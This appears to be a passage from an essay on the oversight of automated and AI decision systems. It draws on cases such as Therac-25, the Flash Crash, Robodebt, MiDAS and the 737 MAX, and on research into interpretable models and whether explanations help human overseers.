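Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues accept Perrow's basic argument that designers and testers are more likely to miss errors in a complex system. They mainly object to how he classified systems. He put whole industries on his chart, although two plants in the same industry can have quite different designs. For instance, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but engineers deliberately design spacecraft to be loosely coupled.

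They also argue that the chart does not match accident records. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining is in a safer corner but has killed many people. Their other example, chemical plants, is weaker because Perrow's chart puts them close to nuclear plants. They add that complexity affects how likely something is to go wrong, while the harm depends on what the system contains.

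Leveson instead treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers first decide which states the whole system must never enter, then ask how each part, person and organisation keeps it out of them. Checking each part for reliability is not enough, because a system can fail with every part working. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 after its legs unfolded and produced a brief, normal signal, which the software registered as a landing. The software then switched off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The designers had missed this interaction, but it was obvious that the engines must keep running until touchdown.

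She and her colleagues also reject Perrow's claim that safety measures always add complexity. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, separate two processes, or fit plugs that go only into the right sockets.

Perrow thought that system accidents were far rarer than accidents caused by a single failed component. In *Accidents, Normal*, he classes none of the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl or the loss of the Challenger space shuttle as a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says these disasters confirmed his warnings, but given those mistakes, they are better evidence for enforcing ordinary safety rules than for adding rules about complexity.

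### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' documents.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each type of treatment. The basic hazard was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied mainly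 on software, which a single programmer had developed from older code.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields. By then the program had read the X-ray setting and started adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but a coding error meant it checked only at the start. Another part of the program picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, which left the machine set to fire the strong beam with no target or filter in the way.

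The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose much lower than the one prescribed. The operator was used to harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later.

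AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the clinic put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could trigger the error at will, which took practice because it required fast typing.

A different error caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a counter that could only hold values from 0 to 255, and it checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. While waiting for the operator, the program repeatedly added one to the counter, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of these passes, with the turntable in a position meant only for using a light to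 line up the patient. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

Testers could have caught the Yakima error by running that routine 256 times with the turntable in the wrong place and checking that it always refused to continue. Even pressing the button at 100 random moments would have given them about a one-in-three chance of finding the fault. AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, but admitted under questioning that he meant hours of use.

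The Tyler error was harder to find because it depended on the operator's speed. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration doubted that testing would discover every error of this kind. Still, AECL could have had experienced operators make corrections at their normal pace, and had someone review how the parts of the program shared data. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^-11.

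AECL could have prevented the deaths without finding either error. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too, but its hardware kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. In September 1985, after the second overdose, a consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. AECL agreed to add one only after the sixth overdose. Although the sequence of events that led to the accident was hard to foresee, the hazard was not, and protecting against the hazard would have covered both errors.

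The program was also tiny by modern standards, since it ran on a computer with 32K of memory. It was hard to test because several tasks ran at once and changed the same data. Program length alone would therefore be a poor basis for deciding how much oversight a system needs.

### The Flash Crash

The programs that interacted in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 belonged to different firms. American share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day, amid worries about European debt. An investment company, Waddell & Reed, then set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, one of the regulators, valued the contracts at over $4 billion.

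According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon resold them. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, as CNNMoney (2010) explained. For example, if volume rose from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 3,600, even if the extra trades were only the same contracts changing hands.

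The price of E-mini futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at the worst moment, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. A five-second automatic halt then stopped the fall in E-minis, though some individual shares went on to trade for a cent. The main indices had lost a further 5% to 6% within minutes, and recovered almost as quickly.

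People still disagree about the cause. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed replied that its sales were only about 1% of the day's trading and that the market could normally absorb them. But the sale took only 20 minutes, so comparing it with the whole day's trading is misleading. *The Flash Crash*, which used detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. American authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016.

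If the high-frequency programs were behaving normally, testing each of them alone would have found nothing wrong. The selling program also did what its instructions required. Waddell & Reed could have simulated it in a falling market where other programs responded to its sales, which would probably have revealed the link between volume and selling. When the company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. But no single firm could have tested the entire market, because its rivals keep their trading programs secret.

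### Safer airliners

Airliners are the strongest evidence against a simple link between complexity and accidents. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Over the same period, airlines replaced the flight engineer with computers, and manufacturers put more software between the pilot and the control surfaces. Airbus, which has an interest in the comparison, finds the lowest rate of fatal accidents in the newest generation of jets, which have computerised flight controls.

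In 2024 airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, according to their trade association, IATA. In 2025 two aircraft collided over Washington in January, and an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June, killing 241 people on board. A single crash can account for most of a year's deaths, so the long-run rate is a better guide to safety than one year's figures.

That rate shows that adding automation does not always make a system more dangerous overall. But engines, pilot training and weather forecasts also improved, so the rate does not isolate the effect of automation. Some of the new equipment, such as collision warnings, is designed specifically to prevent accidents. Regulators also check new airliners in detail before approving them and investigate serious accidents. The record is therefore consistent with complex machines being very safe under strict oversight, though oversight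 can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Automation can make flying safer on average and still produce new kinds of accident. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, now flying by hand with unreliable speed readings, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died.

Perrow explained improvements in aviation differently, arguing that successful industries make their systems simpler and looser over time. Jet engines, for example, have fewer unexpected interactions than piston engines, and controllers keep aircraft in separate lanes. This is plausible, but if people call a system complex when it fails and simple when it becomes safe, no accident record could count against the theory.

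### Measuring complexity before the accident

Perrow conceded, in a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that he might have based his ratings of systems' complexity and tight coupling on a rough idea of how often the systems failed. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" with the examples he had used, and called for tests on other systems with stricter definitions. Leveson and colleagues suggest measuring the connections in actual designs.

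Some researchers have since done so. Frederick Wolf scored American oil refineries by the complexity of their processes and reported in 2001 that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This is better evidence than Perrow's chart because the scores did not depend on the accidents. However, complex refineries are often also larger, so they have more pipes that can leak, and many releases have a single ordinary cause.

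In 2008, Thomas Zimmermann and Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft mapped which parts of the Windows Server 2003 operating system depended on which others. When they used this map to predict which parts would have defects, they found ten percentage points more of the defective parts than they did with standard measures of code complexity. The connections between parts therefore provided information about defects that the complexity of each part did not. But these were ordinary defects in a single product, and predicting where they will occur is much easier than predicting which rare combination of them will cause a disaster.

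## Can simple, readable systems do as much harm?

A simple system can do great harm when an organisation applies it to enough people, even if complexity makes failures more likely. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used little more than a division sum to claim debts from about 433,000 people who had received social security benefits. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the total at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government collected about $751 million. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts.

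### Robodebt

In Australia, a person's benefit each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office received only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. The scheme known as Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was too high for the benefit they had received, and they did not explain the discrepancy, the system raised a debt against them.

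Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December 2017, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims Newstart, then the unemployment benefit, for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. She correctly reports no earnings for those fortnights. Averaging divides the $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the tax year and assigns $1,000 to each.

The size of the resulting debt follows from the rates in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017). A single person could receive $538.80 a fortnight and earn $104 without losing any of it. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $1,000 would therefore reduce it by

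0.50 × $150 + 0.60 × $746 = $522.60

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $6,793.80, or $7,473.18 if the scheme's 10% penalty were added. The annual income total and the arithmetic are both correct. Averaging also understates her income for the months when she had a job, but she was not claiming then, so that error does not reduce the false debt.

Uneven earnings were normal among the people affected. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the Royal Commission into the scheme. His article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, reports that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart had a stable income over the year. Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit forced the government to concede, had worked full-time for six months before becoming a student. When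 the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it concluded that the flaw in income averaging should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) had been comparing tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When staff found a discrepancy, they used to examine the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact payments. They did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. From September 2016, DHS sent out 20,000 letters a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Staff had also averaged people's income before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that the average matched their real income. The data and the calculation were therefore much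 the same as before, but DHS now applied them to far more people, and nobody checked the results. Averaging was still necessary for the harm, since a correct calculation would have produced many unwelcome letters but few false debts.

DHS also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to disprove income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the Royal Commission thought it predictable that DHS would use averaging to raise debts against most of them. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debt.

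Secrecy kept the scheme going. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. One senior official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported these findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

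The Ombudsman, an outside reviewer, examined the system's rules and approved them, reporting in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". He did so partly because officials had given him a false account of the legal advice. The case suggests that readable rules are not enough on their own.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS recalculated those individual debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, so a successful appeal did not help anyone else. Ignoring the rulings was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had rejected it.

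The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government had to refund what it had collected and pay $112 million in the first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered claims and puts the total cost at over $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it includes money the government never collected. It does not account for the deaths that families and the court have linked to the scheme.

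### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. One of its rules spread a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and properly claimed in March could appear to have hidden wages. MiDAS then sent multiple-choice questions about the discrepancy. If no answer arrived, it could find the person guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

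Bad data added to the errors. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing records often led the $47 million system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That well-known figure applies to findings the computer made by itself, as the Associated Press (2017) explained, and it meant that the agency had wrongly accused more than 20,000 people. A larger state review in 2017 covered 62,784 findings and judged 85% wrong where the computer had decided alone and 44% wrong where staff had taken some part. Human involvement may have helped, although staff may also have handled clearer cases, and 44% is still a terrible error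 rate for accusations of fraud.

Another widely quoted figure comes from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appealed fraud accusations were upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) treats this as a 92% error rate. But innocent people are more likely to appeal, so appeal outcomes are a poor estimate of the error rate among everyone accused. All these percentages are shares of fraud findings, and most claims never led to one.

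Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants, accepted that replacing human adjudicators with a computer could be good in itself, but he told Michigan Public (2015) that the state had "cast too big a net". The procedure then made accusations hard to contest. A state audit found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), and some people learned of the accusation too late to appeal. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Meanwhile, the agency kept using what Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) calls "aggressive collection techniques".

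### The Boeing 737 MAX

The control law behind two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX was also short. Boeing fitted larger engines further forward than on earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each activation could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

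On 29 October 2018, the active sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Someone who favours complexity-based oversight could reply that an airliner is a complex system. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the instruments disagree about speed and height, so the crews did face the kind of confusing interaction that Perrow described. But that does not excuse the design, because an engineer needed only the rule and a wiring diagram to ask what would happen if the one sensor failed. Boeing's safety analysis had considered a false activation but assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds.

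Scale mattered less here than in the benefits cases, since fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. Secrecy mattered more. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and told airlines about the system only after the Lion Air crash. The Lion Air pilots faced something like a burden of proof, since they had to work out within minutes that a system they had never heard of was at fault. The nearest equivalent to an appeal was a pair of switches that cut power to the tail motor. The Ethiopian crew used them, then found that at high speed they could not turn the tail back by hand.

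### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is a mixed case because it only partly involved a learning system. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past childcare benefit applications to score the risk that new ones were wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but were not shown the reasons for the scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Many other parents came under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies.

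After that, a simple rule caused most of the harm. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs must repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 therefore owed €10,000. Parents often did not know which document was missing, and officials refused many of them a payment plan, saying they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Appealing rarely helped because the country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

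A fairer model would have selected different families for checks, but they would have faced the same repayment demand. Under a milder rule, a wrongly selected family would have had to do some paperwork and perhaps pay €200. But the discrimination was itself a harm, and the repayment rule did not cause it.

### Is AI just automation?

Josh Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* that the technique matters less than people suppose. Automating a task means replacing a person's judgement with a rule that turns facts into outcomes. A machine-learned model is also such a rule, though one that people found in data rather than wrote. Bureaucracies have always applied rules to people, and critics have long complained that they ignore unusual cases and favour those who know how the rules work. Kroll concludes that the remedies for bureaucracies also suit software,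 including disclosing the rules, measuring how different groups fare, allowing exceptions and holding individuals responsible.

One example is a points formula that Stanford's hospitals used to distribute scarce COVID-19 vaccines. It gave more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of becoming infected. As a result, only five of 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom were treating patients, got a place in the first round, while hundreds of senior staff working from home did. After complaints, a review added two more residents.

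In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) took a similar approach. It asked the government to consider a legal framework for all automation in its services, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of the process, and published rules that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These recommendations apply whether or not a system learns. A law that leaves out rule-based software, as the EU's AI Act largely does, would probably not have covered the averaging in Robodebt.

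In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney, an early critic of averaging, argues that such reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Robodebt partly supports him, since the officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal were working for ministers who wanted savings.

Kroll's argument is weaker on opacity, which he calls a choice. He points out that technology executives can explain in detail how a new ranking algorithm will affect revenue. But this shows only that they can predict its average effect, while a person refused a benefit by a system needs to know why it made one particular decision. Kroll concedes that although complex rules may make fewer errors, those errors are less intuitive and harder to challenge. This is enough to justify some additional duties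 for complex systems, such as better records or an easier appeal, on top of those every consequential system should face.

### Finding the fault afterwards

Readable rules did make these failures easier to diagnose. In 2014, before Robodebt existed, government lawyers saw the legal problem with averaging from a description of the proposal. Every debt that rested on averaging alone had the same flaw, so officials could later identify those debts and cancel them together. Boeing's repair to MCAS was also easy to describe. The revised version compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and activates only once for each high reading.

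The false debts might have been harder to identify and correct with a learned model. Suppose DHS had trained a neural network to estimate fortnightly earnings from people's jobs, ages and work histories. It would probably have been wrong less often than averaging, but nobody could have picked out its false debts with a formula, and each person might have needed payslips to prove the mistake. University of Melbourne researchers write in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) that learned algorithms tend to behave less predictably than programmed ones. The Royal Commission also warned that more complex AI could have even more disastrous effects, partly because people would find it harder to understand where a failure had arisen (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

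This reply is strongest on accuracy in individual cases and weaker on legality. The Solicitor-General objected that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a fortnight unless they had a steady income. A network's estimate would probably fail for much the same reason, and a lawyer could see that without looking inside the network. The Dutch data protection authority likewise established that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful, even though the model was learned. But knowing that nationality was an input is not enough to work out which parents were flagged because of it.

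A quick diagnosis is also of little use if nobody acts on it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. In Australia, averaging ended five years after the lawyers' first warning.

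These four cases show that readable software can do severe harm, which is reason enough to reject any rule that exempts it from oversight. They cannot show how often this happens, because they became known only after the harm was large and someone exposed it, and no one has counted the thousands of payroll, tax and benefit programs that work tolerably well. Rule-based systems have also been used for longer and in more places, so they have had more chances to fail. If failures in learned models are harder to prove, fewer will have reached a court or an inquiry, and a list of famous scandals will make simple systems look worse by comparison than they are.

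## Does being able to see inside a system improve oversight?

Robodebt's flaw was easy to diagnose because people could read the rule. This is a reason to prefer readable systems, but it does not settle whether governments should forbid unreadable ones. An unreadable system may make fewer mistakes, and human overseers may be no better at catching a system's mistakes when they can see how it works.

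### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes interpretable models, which people can follow directly, from black boxes that come with an explanation. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that the explanation cannot be perfectly accurate, because then nobody would need the original model. If the two models agree 90% of the time, about 100 of 1,000 defendants would receive an explanation for a prediction that the original did not make.

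Even a model that closely imitates a system's scores can be misleading about how the system produces them. Journalists at ProPublica built a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all.

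She prefers models such as those produced by CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

share of cases wrongly predicted + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. With data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. Anyone can see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and can argue about whether a court should do so.

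COMPAS is an awkward example, though, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published how it works.

Rudin has better evidence for her claim that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained far more by reading the models' results, finding errors in the data and starting again. She makes this claim mainly about data made up of meaningful facts, such as age or income, and accepts that deep learning performs much better on images.

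She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, words the strict rule so that the organisation must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This burden is much heavier because a critic can show that such a model exists by building one, but nobody can test every possible model to prove that none does. The survey accepts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. The reporting duty seems easier to enforce, and it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a stricter rule is worthwhile.

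### Can accuracy replace understanding?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed this was false.

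Insisting on explanations could cause a lot of harm. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but explains nothing, and a doctor who explains everything but is wrong 15% of the time. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool, even though choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. London considers a general preference for simpler models a prejudice that can cause deaths.

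He and Rudin disagree less than it seems. Her original rule applies only when a readable model is equally accurate, and he objects to giving up accuracy. Her rule would allow an opaque model where it is more accurate, as it often is with images. They still disagree about how often this happens, which is a factual question, and about who has to prove it.

London's comparison with drugs also depends on what the test measures. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. The records showed fewer deaths among these patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld it from the patients it was keeping alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model in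 which they could see and correct the weight for asthma.

The network would have passed a test on past records. A randomised trial of the doctors' decisions might have caught the problem, but only after some patients had gone without care. London's argument is therefore strongest when someone has tested a model in the decision it will support, as drug regulators require for a new medicine. A model's inputs may also change from one hospital to the next, whereas a drug stays the same. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. Such a model may do well in the hospital that supplied its data, then do badly after the hospital buys new equipment.

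The comparison is weaker outside medicine, because a patient mainly wants a treatment to work, but a defendant held in jail is also entitled to know why.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This compromise works only if the clinician can tell when the system is wrong.

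### Are people held to a lower standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object that critics ask more of machines than of people. They point out that officials deciding on bail or a loan rely heavily on hunches, and often invent their reasons afterwards without realising it. When people explain a decision, they usually name one or two important factors rather than describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think machines should give this ordinary kind.

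Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The evidence on hunches gives the first premise some support. The second is doubtful because an agency can choose a more readable model, an option it doesn't have with human brains. If a list of three rules predicts as well as a secret score, the fact that judges are also opaque doesn't justify keeping the score.

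People also face controls, partly because nobody can see inside their minds. Several judges hear an appeal, and a loan officer's manager can compare the officer's refusals with those of colleagues. Equal treatment would require equally strong controls on machines, and perhaps machines need stronger ones, since a model repeats the same error everywhere it is used. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

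The argument is stronger as a warning about what would replace a banned model. If the alternative is an official who follows a hunch and makes more mistakes, a ban reduces accuracy without making the decision more transparent.

### What operators do with what they see

Seeing inside a system helps different people in different ways. An operator has one case to decide, perhaps within a minute, while an auditor can spend weeks on the whole system. Someone contesting a decision cares about a single case and usually knows its facts better than anyone else.

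*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 members of the public took the operator's role, estimating the prices of flats with help from a formula. In the main design, the formula used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and almost identical predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the formula.

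The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact formula did. Participants would have done better on average by copying the formula's predictions. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

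In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among those who saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat.

The harm from transparency was therefore easy to prevent, but seeing the weights did not help people correct the model's large errors in any of the experiments. This is a bigger problem for Rudin's argument than a failure of explanations would be, because a two-fact formula is the kind of model she recommends. However, the participants were not experts, did only one kind of task, and received a small flat fee.

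In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases alone and then six with predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the six. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

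| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy when working alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased models by about two points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than when working alone. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but this did not deter clinicians. The cases were written, so clinicians could not order another test or see how the patient responded.

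A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin had already given an example where the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Jabbour's result is therefore evidence against this kind of explanation, but it is only weak evidence about models that people can read directly.

Other medical experiments show why the choice of test matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but the advice was correct in every case, so an explanation that merely made people trust the advice more would also have improved their accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 papers as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read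 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the extra gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heatmap explanations highly for clarity and trust, but users' approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Jabbour's clinicians gained an extra 1.5 points when the standard model came with heatmaps, which fits this view, though the confidence intervals for the gains with and without heatmaps overlap heavily. But a regulator who requires explanations to protect against faulty models needs evidence from faulty models, and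 explanations have performed poorly in those tests.

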